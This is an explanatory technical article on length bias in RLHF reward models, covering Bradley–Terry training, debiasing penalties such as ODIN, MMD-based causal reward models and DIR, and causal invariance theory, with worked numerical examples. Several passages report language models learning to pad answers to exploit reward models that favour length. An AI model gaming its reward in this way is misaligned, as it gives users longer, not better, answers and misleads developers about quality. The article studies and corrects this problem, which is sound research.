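# How making a reward model independent of length or topic can remove real quality signal

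## Reward models and attributes that should not count

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that rates how good the answer is. Developers of large language models need these scores for tasks that have no answer key, such as explaining something or giving advice. They train the reward model on human judgments so that it can stand in for a human judge, then use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

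Reward models also learn the habits of the people whose judgments they are trained on. The best-documented example is length bias, a tendency to score long answers above short ones regardless of content. A common remedy is to penalise any statistical link between score and length. But long answers are sometimes better, so the penalty can remove information about quality along with the bias.

### From comparisons to scores

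The training data consist of preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The mark is the label. To get from labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, write it for a prompt $x$, two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a score $r$:

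$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In words, the chance that an annotator picks the first answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the loss

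$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all pairs. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points the cost drops to 0.13, and if it trails by two points the cost rises to 2.13.

This formula has no term for quality. Any property of the text that helps predict the label can lower the loss, and length is an easy one to use. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer in a pair was the chosen one. It was chosen 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions, and 59.6% and 63.1% of the time on two other datasets. A model whose only input is which answer is longer would reach its lowest loss on WebGPT by scoring the longer answer about 0.23 points higher,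 since $\sigma(0.23)$ is roughly 0.557. This would reduce the loss only from 0.693 to 0.687, but training favors even small reductions.

The finished scores then shape the language model. Training searches for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting language model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The formula rewards answers with high scores and subtracts this penalty. Developers can also skip this stage, sample several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In both uses, whatever the score wrongly favours appears in the output.

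### Quality, labels and nuisance attributes

Quality is how good an answer is by the standard the designers intend. A label records which answer one annotator picked, and that can differ from which answer is better. Wang and colleagues show this in a causal diagram. The text of an answer determines its true reward, which influences the label, but an attribute such as length also affects the label directly, through annotator bias. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this bias, because the new labels have it too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical questions and found that the preferred ones were systematically longer, even where the extra length brought no gain on the measures that matter for safety.

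A nuisance attribute is a property of an answer that designers do not want the score to depend on. Length is the usual example. Topic is another, since an answer about medicine should not outscore one about cooking because of its subject. Designers decide which attributes are nuisances, and they may be wrong, or right only for some prompts.

Statistical dependence and causal effect also need separating. Score and length are dependent if knowing the length of an answer changes what score one should expect. Length has a causal effect on the score if altering the length alone would alter the score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put the two side by side. For an attribute $W$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), a simple measure of dependence is the gap between group averages,

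$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid W=1]-\mathbb{E}[r \mid W=0],$$

while the average causal effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,Y(1))-r(x,Y(0))\big],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of the same answer that differ in the attribute and in nothing else.

Suppose an audit of a reward model finds that answers above 200 words score one point higher, on average, than shorter ones. Perhaps annotators favored length itself, and the reward model learned this preference from their ratings. Perhaps the long answers contain more facts, which raise their scores. Or a stronger language model may have written most of the long answers and made fewer mistakes in them. The audit would show the same one-point gap in each case.

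Only a comparison that holds content fixed can separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used some pairs in which the longer answer is the shorter one plus filler, and others in which the longer answer is complete and the shorter one is cut off. Word count alone cannot distinguish the two sets. The paper tested language models acting as judges, which are closely related to reward models. On the filler pairs, Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer answer (+0.44, where zero is neutral), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12). Claude Sonnet 4 still favoured the complete answer on the cut-off pairs.

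Reber and colleagues tested whether length itself changes the scores given by reward models near the top of a public ranking. They had a language model rewrite each answer to change its length, then rewrite the result back, and compared the two rewritten versions so that incidental polishing would cancel out. The measured effect of length was much smaller than the gap between long and short answers in the raw data, and they suggest that reported length bias may be largely an artefact of the cruder measurement. That seems too strong as a general claim, because language models trained on such scores tend to write longer answers. Length is also hard to change by itself, since a rewriter that adds facts changes the content too, and one that adds only words tests how the reward model responds to filler.

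### Why designers suppress length

The bias toward longer answers starts with the annotators, and partly with their instructions. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that annotation guidelines ask for the more informative answer, which is usually longer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest association with the rating. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, after controlling for the other features and for which model wrote the answer.

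Reward models then amplify the correlations in their training data. In WebGPT, humans preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. Yet when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on this data, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt, and it predicted the human choice in only 61.5% of pairs. They argue that most pairs are hard and teach the model little, so it learns mainly from the easy pairs, in which the longer answer usually won. Most of the model's confident mistakes came from favoring the longer answer.

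In the same experiments by Singhal and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the average WebGPT answer from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward score remained. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56% of the time, against 58% for the model trained with the reward model. The judges may themselves favour longer answers, which could explain part of the near tie. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller increase with a different base model, from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 261 after.

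Padding wastes readers' time, but developers also worry that a reward model that relies on length may overlook content. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) gives this as its reason for correcting length bias. If the score rises with every added paragraph, training on it does little to improve what those paragraphs say.

### When length belongs in the score

Bu and colleagues object to treating length the same way for every prompt. They argue that people who write the open-ended request "Explain to me like I'm five" want a fuller answer with the steps spelled out, so length correlates with what they want. "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" calls for a direct reply. A reward model should ignore length on the garlic question, but if it also ignores length on the request for an explanation, it may stop rewarding the detail that made the longer answer better.

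The data are less clear-cut than the examples. An explanation for a five-year-old does not obviously need to be long. Bu and colleagues also divided WebGPT by which answer the annotator chose, not by the prompt. They put a pair in the "length-neutral" part if the annotator chose the shorter answer, and in the "length-sensitive" part otherwise. The length-sensitive part therefore includes both pairs in which the longer answer was better and pairs in which padding misled the annotator.

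Chen and colleagues found evidence that preferences about length vary between people and prompts. In written feedback, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers and 7% asked for shorter ones. Both figures are undercounts, since the automatic coding caught only about a fifth of such requests. People who asked for brevity gave length less weight in their ratings of other conversations. Participants gave length more weight when prompts were longer or topics were controversial. They also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, either because those answers contained more information or because they only appeared to; the data fit both explanations.

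*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a debiasing method, lists among its limitations that true human preferences may depend on length, because people rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones and sometimes ask for them outright. Common measures of length, such as token counts and verbosity ratings, don't distinguish useful detail from repetition. Under the annotation guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human comparisons, an answer gets the top verbosity rating whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail".

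An independence penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the statistical dependence between a reward model's score and an attribute such as length. The penalty applies whatever the cause of that dependence. If longer answers score higher partly because they are better, it may remove real quality signal from the score along with the bias.

### Overcorrection and deserved losses

Overcorrection occurs when removing a bias from the score also removes variation that reflects quality. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define it as a case where the language model trained on the corrected scores produces answers of lower true quality, and no other unwanted feature has replaced the old one. They identify two causes. The first is a correction so large that length begins to count against an answer, which a smaller correction fixes. The second is that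 the attribute carries real information about quality, in which case changing the size of the correction generally does not help.

Overcorrection seems to be common in current reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) lengthened correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model scored the longer versions higher. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, scored them lower, sometimes below concise wrong answers.

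A drop in accuracy does not by itself show overcorrection. Developers usually measure accuracy by how often a reward model ranks a pair the way the annotator did, so if some labels are biased, a better model must disagree with them. Suppose an annotator labels 100 pairs, correctly choosing the longer answer in 60 and the shorter answer in 25. In the other 15, the shorter answer is better, but the annotator chooses the longer one because of its length.

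| Reward model | Pairs ranked as the label has them | Pairs ranked by quality |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 100 | 85 |
| Follows quality exactly | 85 | 100 |
| Drops the length bias, but now misranks 20 of the 60 pairs in which the longer answer is better | 65 | 80 |

The model that follows quality loses 15 points of agreement with the labels, as it should. The overcorrected model loses 35 points, the same 15 plus 20 from discarding real quality signal. The extra loss leaves it worse at judging quality than the biased model it replaced. Someone who has only the labels sees agreement fall from 100 to 65 and cannot tell how much of the drop is harmful. Bu and colleagues report that two existing debiasing methods lowered agreement with human choices, and such a drop can include both kinds of loss.

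## How training forces scores to be independent of an attribute

An independence penalty turns the training loss of a reward model into

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda D$$

$L$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs, $D$ is an estimate of how strongly the score depends on the nuisance attribute, and $\lambda$ is a weight that developers choose. Training recalculates $D$ on each batch of data, often of about a hundred pairs. The methods differ in how they measure dependence and where in the model they measure it.

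Some methods measure dependence on the attribute in the final score, and others measure it one step earlier, in the numbers used to compute the score. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a trained language model. The body of the network turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. A final linear layer, the head, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score, $r = w\cdot h$. Length can therefore be encoded in $h$ without affecting $r$, if the head gives it no weight.

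### Penalising correlation

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put two heads on the same hidden state. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the label:

$$L^R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(y_w)+r^L(y_w)-r^Q(y_l)-r^L(y_l)\big)\big]$$

This lets length explain as much of the labels as it can, but through a head that developers later throw away. A second term sorts the signal between the heads. It uses the Pearson correlation, which for answers with scores $r_i$ and lengths $\ell_i$ is

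$$\rho(r,\ell)=\frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(\ell_i-\bar \ell)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar \ell)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that a straight line through the scores, plotted against length, would be flat. ODIN adds

$$L^{\text{len}} = \big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell)$$

which reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third term, $L^O = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, is zero when the weights of the two heads are at right angles, so that the heads read different directions of the hidden state. The full loss is

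$$L^R + \lambda_L\big[L^{\text{len}}(y_w)+L^{\text{len}}(y_l)\big] + \lambda_O L^O$$

with both weights set to 1. A quality head whose weights are all zero would satisfy the penalties without judging anything, and *ODIN* applies weight normalisation to both heads to prevent this. Reinforcement learning then uses $r^Q$ alone.

The method needs only a token count for each answer. It drives the linear trend between length and score to zero, but other kinds of dependence can survive. If answers of 100, 300 and 500 tokens score 1, 2 and 1, the correlation is exactly zero, although length predicts the score very well. The loss also has separate terms for chosen and rejected answers, so as written it measures the correlation within each group. Chosen answers could therefore be both longer and higher-scoring than rejected ones without adding to the penalty.

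### Matching whole distributions

Wang and colleagues wanted a method that would work for many kinds of bias, where ODIN deals only with length, and took their reasoning from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. The ideal there is counterfactual invariance. If $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been with the attribute set to $z$, an invariant score satisfies

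$$r(X(z)) = r(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

Ordinary data contain each answer at only one length, so we can't use them to check whether a score would stay the same if only the length changed. But Veitch and colleagues proved that, under certain causal structures, a score $r$ that is invariant to an attribute $Z$ must also be statistically independent of it, and we can test for independence on ordinary data. Depending on the structure, the score must be independent of the attribute either marginally, $r \perp Z$, or conditionally on the label $Y$, $r \perp Z \mid Y$.

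To measure departures from independence, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. Take every function $f$ in some class, average it over each distribution, and find the largest gap:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \sup_{f}\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[f(a)]-\mathbb{E}_{b\sim Q}[f(b)]\big)^2$$

The class consists of functions of limited size built from a kernel $k(a,b)$, a formula for how similar two scores are. One common kernel is the Gaussian, $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2s^2}$, which is 1 for equal scores and falls towards zero as they move apart. Nobody has to search through the functions, because the largest gap has a simple form:

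$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The formula compares how similar scores are within each group with how similar they are between groups. With a Gaussian kernel, its value is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it detects differences in spread and shape as well as in the average.

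For an attribute and a label that each take two values, Veitch and colleagues write the penalties as

$$D_{\text{marg}}=\text{MMD}\big(P(r\mid Z{=}0),\,P(r\mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

$$D_{\text{cond}}=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\text{MMD}\big(P(r\mid Z{=}0,Y{=}y),\,P(r\mid Z{=}1,Y{=}y)\big)$$

Length takes many values, so Wang and colleagues sort the answers into $M$ length bins and add up the discrepancy over all pairs of bins:

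$$L+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. Bins also work for attributes that have no natural order. To reduce demographic bias, the same team made 60 of them from combinations of words for age, gender and race.

They call this version unconditional. Their conditional version divides the answers into chosen and rejected and applies the penalty within each group. Suppose every chosen answer scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0, and annotators chose 60% of the long answers but only 40% of the short ones. Long answers then average 0.6 and short ones 0.4. The unconditional version penalizes that gap, but the conditional penalty is zero because length doesn't affect scores within either group. Which version is appropriate depends on what caused the link between the attribute and the label. A preference label is also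 a weak stand-in for quality here, because it records only that annotators preferred an answer to one other answer. The chosen answer to one prompt can be worse than the rejected answer to another.

The penalty misses some dependence because scores can still rise with length inside a bin. Narrower bins hold fewer answers, which makes the estimates noisy. Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 bins with batches of 128 pairs. Thirty equally full bins would hold eight or nine answers each, and about half as many in the conditional version.

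Pooling answers to different prompts leaves a larger gap. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, another has answers of 500 and 600, and in each pair the shorter answer scores 0 and the longer one scores 1. If one bin holds answers under 300 tokens and the other holds the rest, each contains a 0 and a 1, so the unconditional penalty is zero even though the longer answer wins by a full point on both prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the probability of every label unchanged. Training can therefore satisfy the penalty by shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, without increasing the ranking loss. Fein and colleagues similarly warn that when developers correct finished scores using pooled data, the correction may not help pick the best of several answers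 to one prompt.

Even perfect independence does not guarantee invariance. For example, if a score adds a point for length and subtracts a point for bullet lists, and the long answers in the training data are the ones with bullet lists, the two effects cancel and the score looks independent of length. Lengthening an answer without adding a list would still raise its score.

### Limiting information about which answer is longer

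DIR, the method of Li and colleagues, compares the two answers within a pair. It uses relative attributes because a small network can hardly recover an exact token count from a hidden state. The attribute becomes binary, with $b=1$ if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and $b=0$ otherwise. The input is the difference between the two hidden states, $\Delta h = h_w - h_l$. Subtraction cancels any shift common to both answers, which closes the gap left by pooling.

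The penalty concerns the mutual information between $\Delta h$ and $b$:

$$I(\Delta h;b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\Delta h,b)}{p(\Delta h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

This is zero only if the two are independent, whatever the form of the relationship. It is also very hard to calculate for lists of thousands of numbers, so Li and colleagues minimise an upper bound. They train a small two-layer classifier $q$ to guess $b$ from $\Delta h$, and on a batch of $B$ pairs they compute

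$$\hat I=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid\Delta h_i)-\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j\mid\Delta h_i)\Big]$$

The first term is high when the classifier gives the true value a high probability. The second term evaluates the same prediction on values of $b$ taken from the whole batch. If $\Delta h$ contains no information about length, the two terms are equal and the estimate is zero.

Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half the pairs, and the classifier guesses right 90% of the time and always gives its guess a probability of 0.9. The first term averages −0.33 and the second −1.20, so the bound is 0.88. The true information is only 0.37, so the penalty can greatly overstate the dependence. Each training round first updates the classifier while holding the reward model fixed, then updates the reward model to lower $L+\lambda\hat I$. Li and colleagues print $\hat I$ with a minus sign,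 which contradicts their stated aim of reducing the information. To remove several attributes at once, they add a separate classifier and weight for each.

Since $\Delta h$ is the chosen answer's $h$ minus the rejected answer's, the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a margin of $w\cdot\Delta h$. If the penalty succeeds, this margin has the same distribution whether the chosen answer is the longer or the shorter one. The classifier may still miss a pattern that a larger network would find, in which case the estimate falls to zero while some dependence remains. Margins can also vary with how large the length difference is, because $b$ records only which answer is longer.

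In another respect, the penalty is stricter than it needs to be. The score cannot carry more information about length than the hidden states do, so removing that information from the hidden states makes the score independent of length. A head that ignored length would have the same effect on the score. Without length information in its hidden states, a reward model would have difficulty detecting whether an answer kept to a word limit.

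Wang and colleagues' causal reward model matches the scores of length bins with one another, and even its conditional version never compares chosen answers with rejected ones. Li and colleagues are therefore wrong about this model when they criticise distribution matching for making the scores of chosen and rejected answers alike, which they warn could collapse the scores of "functionally distinct response groups". A narrower form of their objection holds. If the long bin contains more good answers, forcing its scores to match those of the short bin erases a real difference. The same objection applies to DIR, which would have to shrink the margins of long answers that deserve to win by more. Li and colleagues did not test the causal reward model, whose code they list as unavailable.

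### Removing the attribute from the hidden state

An older technique sets two networks against each other. An adversary tries to predict the attribute from the hidden state, and the body of the reward model learns to make it fail:

$$\min_{\text{reward model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\; L-\lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's prediction error. Developers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the two networks. The layer passes the hidden state forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the same training step that improves the adversary's predictions also changes the hidden state to make those predictions harder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use an adversary in this way to make a reward model discard a proxy for prompt type.

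Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the hidden state into a part that determines the score and a part that does not. They train an adversary to predict the human preference, rather than an unwanted attribute, from the second part, so nobody has to name the unwanted attributes in advance. But if length helps to predict the label, this adversary pushes the model to remove length from the second part, while another term in the loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original hidden state. Keeping length out of the score then seems to depend on a separate limit on how much information the first part can hold.

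Adversaries fail in a way that is easy to miss. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, recall an earlier finding by Elazar and Goldberg. After adversarial training had apparently hidden an attribute, a new classifier with the same architecture could often still recover it. The model had learned to defeat one particular opponent. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection instead, which works on hidden states that a finished network has produced:

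1. Train a linear classifier, with weights $u$, to predict the attribute from $h$.
2. Remove the direction it used, by replacing $h$ with $\big(I-\tfrac{uu^{\top}}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\big)h$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than guessing the most common value.
4. Freeze the network and retrain only its last layer on the projected hidden states.

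One round is rarely enough, because many directions can each encode part of the attribute. For a numerical attribute such as length, a linear regression can replace the classifier. A variant trains each classifier on examples from a single class of the main task, so it corresponds to the conditional penalty.

The procedure removes only linear information. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by using non-linear classifiers to find the directions to remove. The remaining information probably matters less in a reward model with a linear head, where it can do little to raise the average score of long answers.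 The spread of scores could still differ between long and short answers.

Fein and colleagues apply a much lighter version to finished reward models. They take verbose and concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions, compute the average hidden state of each set, and scale the difference to a direction $p$ of length one. Then they replace $h$ with $h-\alpha(p^{\top}h)\,p$, usually with $\alpha=1$. Since $p$ points from one average to the other, full removal makes the average scores of the two sets exactly equal. With a linear head, this is equivalent to changing the head's weights from $w$ to $w-\alpha(p^{\top}w)\,p$. *BiasReducer* (2026) also edits the head. It uses rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer to learn how the model represents length, then sets the size of the edit for each new dataset. Fein and colleagues aim only for scores that do not change with length when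 correctness stays the same, not for scores that are independent of length overall.

### Six answers by hand

A batch of six answers is enough to show the problem with the broader goal. Suppose all six respond to a prompt asking how vaccines work, and a reward model's scores match their quality exactly.

| Answer | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct outline | 100 | 2 |
| B: outline with an error | 200 | 1 |
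| C: breaks off halfway | 200 | 1 |
| D: outline with one example | 300 | 2 |
| E: full explanation | 400 | 3 |
| F: full explanation with several examples | 600 | 5 |

Annotators compared the six responses in three pairs and correctly chose A over B, E over C, and F over D. The average length is 300 tokens, so the deviations in hundreds of tokens are −2, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 3. Multiplying each deviation by the response's score and adding the products gives −4 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 3 + 15 = 12. The square root of the summed squared deviations is 4 for length and 3.37 for the scores, so the correlation between length and score is 12 / (4 × 3.37) = 0.89.

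The table shows what happens when we lower the score of F, the best answer, and leave the other scores unchanged. The ranking loss is the average over the three pairs, and each total is the ranking loss plus $\lambda$ times the correlation.

| Score of F | Correlation with length | Ranking loss | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
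| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The penalty disappears when F scores 1, the same as the answer that contains an error and lower than D, which F should beat. Lowering F's score from 5 to 1 also cuts the squared MMD from 0.64 to 0.19, with A, B and C in a short bin, the rest in a long one, and a Gaussian kernel of width 1. If only the chosen answers (A, E and F) are counted, the correlation starts at 0.95 and reaches zero when F scores about 1.9, still just below D. DIR works on hidden states, but it would respond to a pattern visible in the margins, where the longer winners, E and F, win by 2 and 3 points and the shorter winner, A, wins by 1.

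Training could also raise A's score or lower E's, rather than correct only F's. But quality has a correlation of 0.89 with length in this batch, so any set of scores with zero correlation must misstate the quality of some answer. Lamparth and colleagues make the same point about subtracting a fitted curve of score against length, which assumes that the true reward is independent of length. If F had been 600 tokens of padding that wrongly scored 5, every correlation in the table would be the same, and lowering its score would be right.

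### What the weight controls

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes dependence relative to ranking loss. In the example, the row with the lowest total has F at 5 when $\lambda=0.1$ and at 1 when $\lambda=1$. Among the four rows, the switch comes at about $\lambda=0.47$. A small weight therefore leaves most of the dependence in place, including any part that is bias, while a large one removes dependence even where the labels clearly support it.

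The effect of a weight of 1 differs between methods. A correlation penalty adds at most $\lambda$ per group of answers, whereas the MMD penalty is a sum over pairs of bins and tends to grow with the number of bins. Wang and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 100 for length. Li and colleagues tried 0.1 to 10, settled on 1, and described the result at 10 as "over-correction".

The simplest way to satisfy a distribution-matching penalty is to give every answer the same score, which is independent of length and of everything else. When Veitch and colleagues made the penalty too strong while training a text classifier, the classifier returned the same label for every input.

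## Causal links that make independence discard quality

Distinguishing the full explanation in the vaccine example from 600 tokens of padding requires knowing whether length affected the content, the content affected the length, or something else affected both. Veitch and colleagues built their theory around such causal questions.

### Dividing a text by cause and effect

One of their examples is a program that reads a product review and predicts whether customers will vote it helpful. The text is $X$, the vote is the label $Y$, and the reviewer's sentiment is the nuisance attribute $Z$. The program is counterfactually invariant if its prediction for each review would have been the same had the reviewer felt differently about the product.

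Invariance to sentiment is a demanding requirement because changing a review's sentiment changes everything in the review that depends on it, not just words like "great" and "bad". Veitch and colleagues point out that a very enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A prediction that is invariant to enthusiasm cannot depend on this extra detail, even though the detail is a good reason to vote for the review.

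They divide the text into three parts:

- $X_Z^{\perp}$, the unaffected part, does not depend on the attribute but may affect the label. An example is the shoe size the reviewer ordered.
- $X_Y^{\perp}$, the inert part, does not affect the label but may depend on the attribute. Exclamation marks belong here if they sway no voters.
- $X_{Y\wedge Z}$, the shared part, depends on the attribute and also affects the label. The enthusiastic reviewer's extra detail belongs here.

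A score is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the unaffected part. The theory does not require listing what each part contains.

The attribute can predict the label because it affects the label through the shared part. It can also predict the label without affecting it, through a common cause or selection. For example, if people who review books are more upbeat, and people who buy books give more helpful votes, then product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes. Selection can create the link when the dataset includes only some cases. If it covers only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many while most romantic comedies do, then genre predicts ratings within the dataset.

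Veitch and colleagues call the association purely spurious if

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z$$

This condition means that once we know the unaffected part and the attribute, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. The enthusiastic reviewer example violates this condition because two equally enthusiastic people can write reviews with different amounts of detail, and the detail affects the votes. But if enthusiasm exactly determined the amount of detail, the condition would hold even though the detail still helped readers. The idea behind the formula is stricter, requiring that no part of the link between attribute and label run through text that makes a review better.

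### Which independence condition follows

An invariant score must be marginally or conditionally independent of the attribute, depending on how the data arose (Theorem 3.2).

| How the data arose | What an invariant score must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The label affects the text, as when a reviewer settles on a star rating and writes to match | $r \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The text affects the label; a common cause may link attribute and label, but there is no selection | $r \perp Z$ |
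| The text affects the label; there may be selection but no common cause, and the association is purely spurious | $r \perp Z \mid Y$ |

Annotators read two answers before choosing one, so preference data belong in the lower two rows.

An invariant score depends only on the unaffected part of the text, so it is independent of the attribute whenever that part is. In the middle row, the unaffected part and the attribute both influence the label but have no other connection. They are therefore independent across the whole dataset, though usually not among examples with the same label.

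Suppose half the short answers and half the long answers are good, and annotators approve all the long answers but only the good short ones. A score of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones has no length bias, since it averages 0.5 at both lengths. Among approved answers, however, it averages 1 for short answers and 0.5 for long ones, because only half of the long ones are good. The marginal penalty would leave this unbiased score unchanged, but a conditional penalty based on these labels would push it to rate good short answers lower or bad long answers higher.

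Veitch and colleagues warn that a penalty that does not match the causal structure may fail to produce invariance, or may discard more information than necessary. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that no single independence condition is valid for every causal structure they considered. They measured the effect of a mismatch on photographs of toys, where lighting predicted the type of toy in the training data. The matching condition, independence within each type of toy and each source of photographs, gave 85.4% accuracy on new photographs. Marginal independence gave 72.7%, and training without a penalty gave 65.5%. However, accuracy under a mismatched condition fell below 40% as the penalty's weight rose.

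Even the matching penalty can remove quality signal. The middle row of the table does not require the association to be purely spurious, so marginal independence can be the right condition for invariance when there is a large shared part. In that case, invariance itself requires losing the quality signal in the shared part.

### Independence without invariance

The theorem shows that an invariant score is independent, but a score can be independent without being invariant, as in the earlier example of long answers with bullet lists. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, invariance concerns each individual text, while independence concerns distributions over many texts. Second, the training data may lack some values of the attribute, or the causal graph may omit a common cause of the attribute and the text.

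A reward model's scores can be independent of length even when changing any answer's length would change its score. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, analyse a case that translates easily to reward models. Suppose every score is either high or low, and lengthening an answer turns a low score into a high one for half of all answers and a high score into a low one for the rest. Half of the short answers and half of the long answers then score high, so score and length are independent. A reward model that ignored length entirely could produce the same data. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a two-valued score would change if an attribute such as length changed.

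They also show that if all the variables are discrete and the attribute affects every one of them, then in almost all causal models the only invariant scores are constants. Exceptions require effects that cancel exactly. This is a problem for length, because few features of an answer would stay the same if its writer had 50 words instead of 500. A reward model that is strictly invariant to length could therefore have almost nothing to score.

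Anthis and Veitch (2023) reach a more encouraging result in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. They find that invariance and marginal independence are equivalent in a structure where an attribute distorts the recorded label but not the true one. In their example, race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one. Annotator bias is similar, because length distorts the recorded label when annotators favour long answers for their length.

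That equivalence assumes that the association is purely spurious, which rules out a shared part, and that no causal effects cancel exactly. The second assumption is reasonable for unadjusted data. It is much less safe for a reward model trained with an independence penalty, because the training favors any set of scores whose length effects cancel out.

### When the invariant score is the best one

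Invariance has a clear benefit when the link between attribute and label is unstable. Theorem 4.4 covers every dataset that has the same causal relations and the same proportion of each label as the training data, but different common causes or selection. Sentiment might correlate positively with helpful votes in one such dataset and negatively in another. The theorem concerns the predictor whose highest loss on any of these datasets is smallest.

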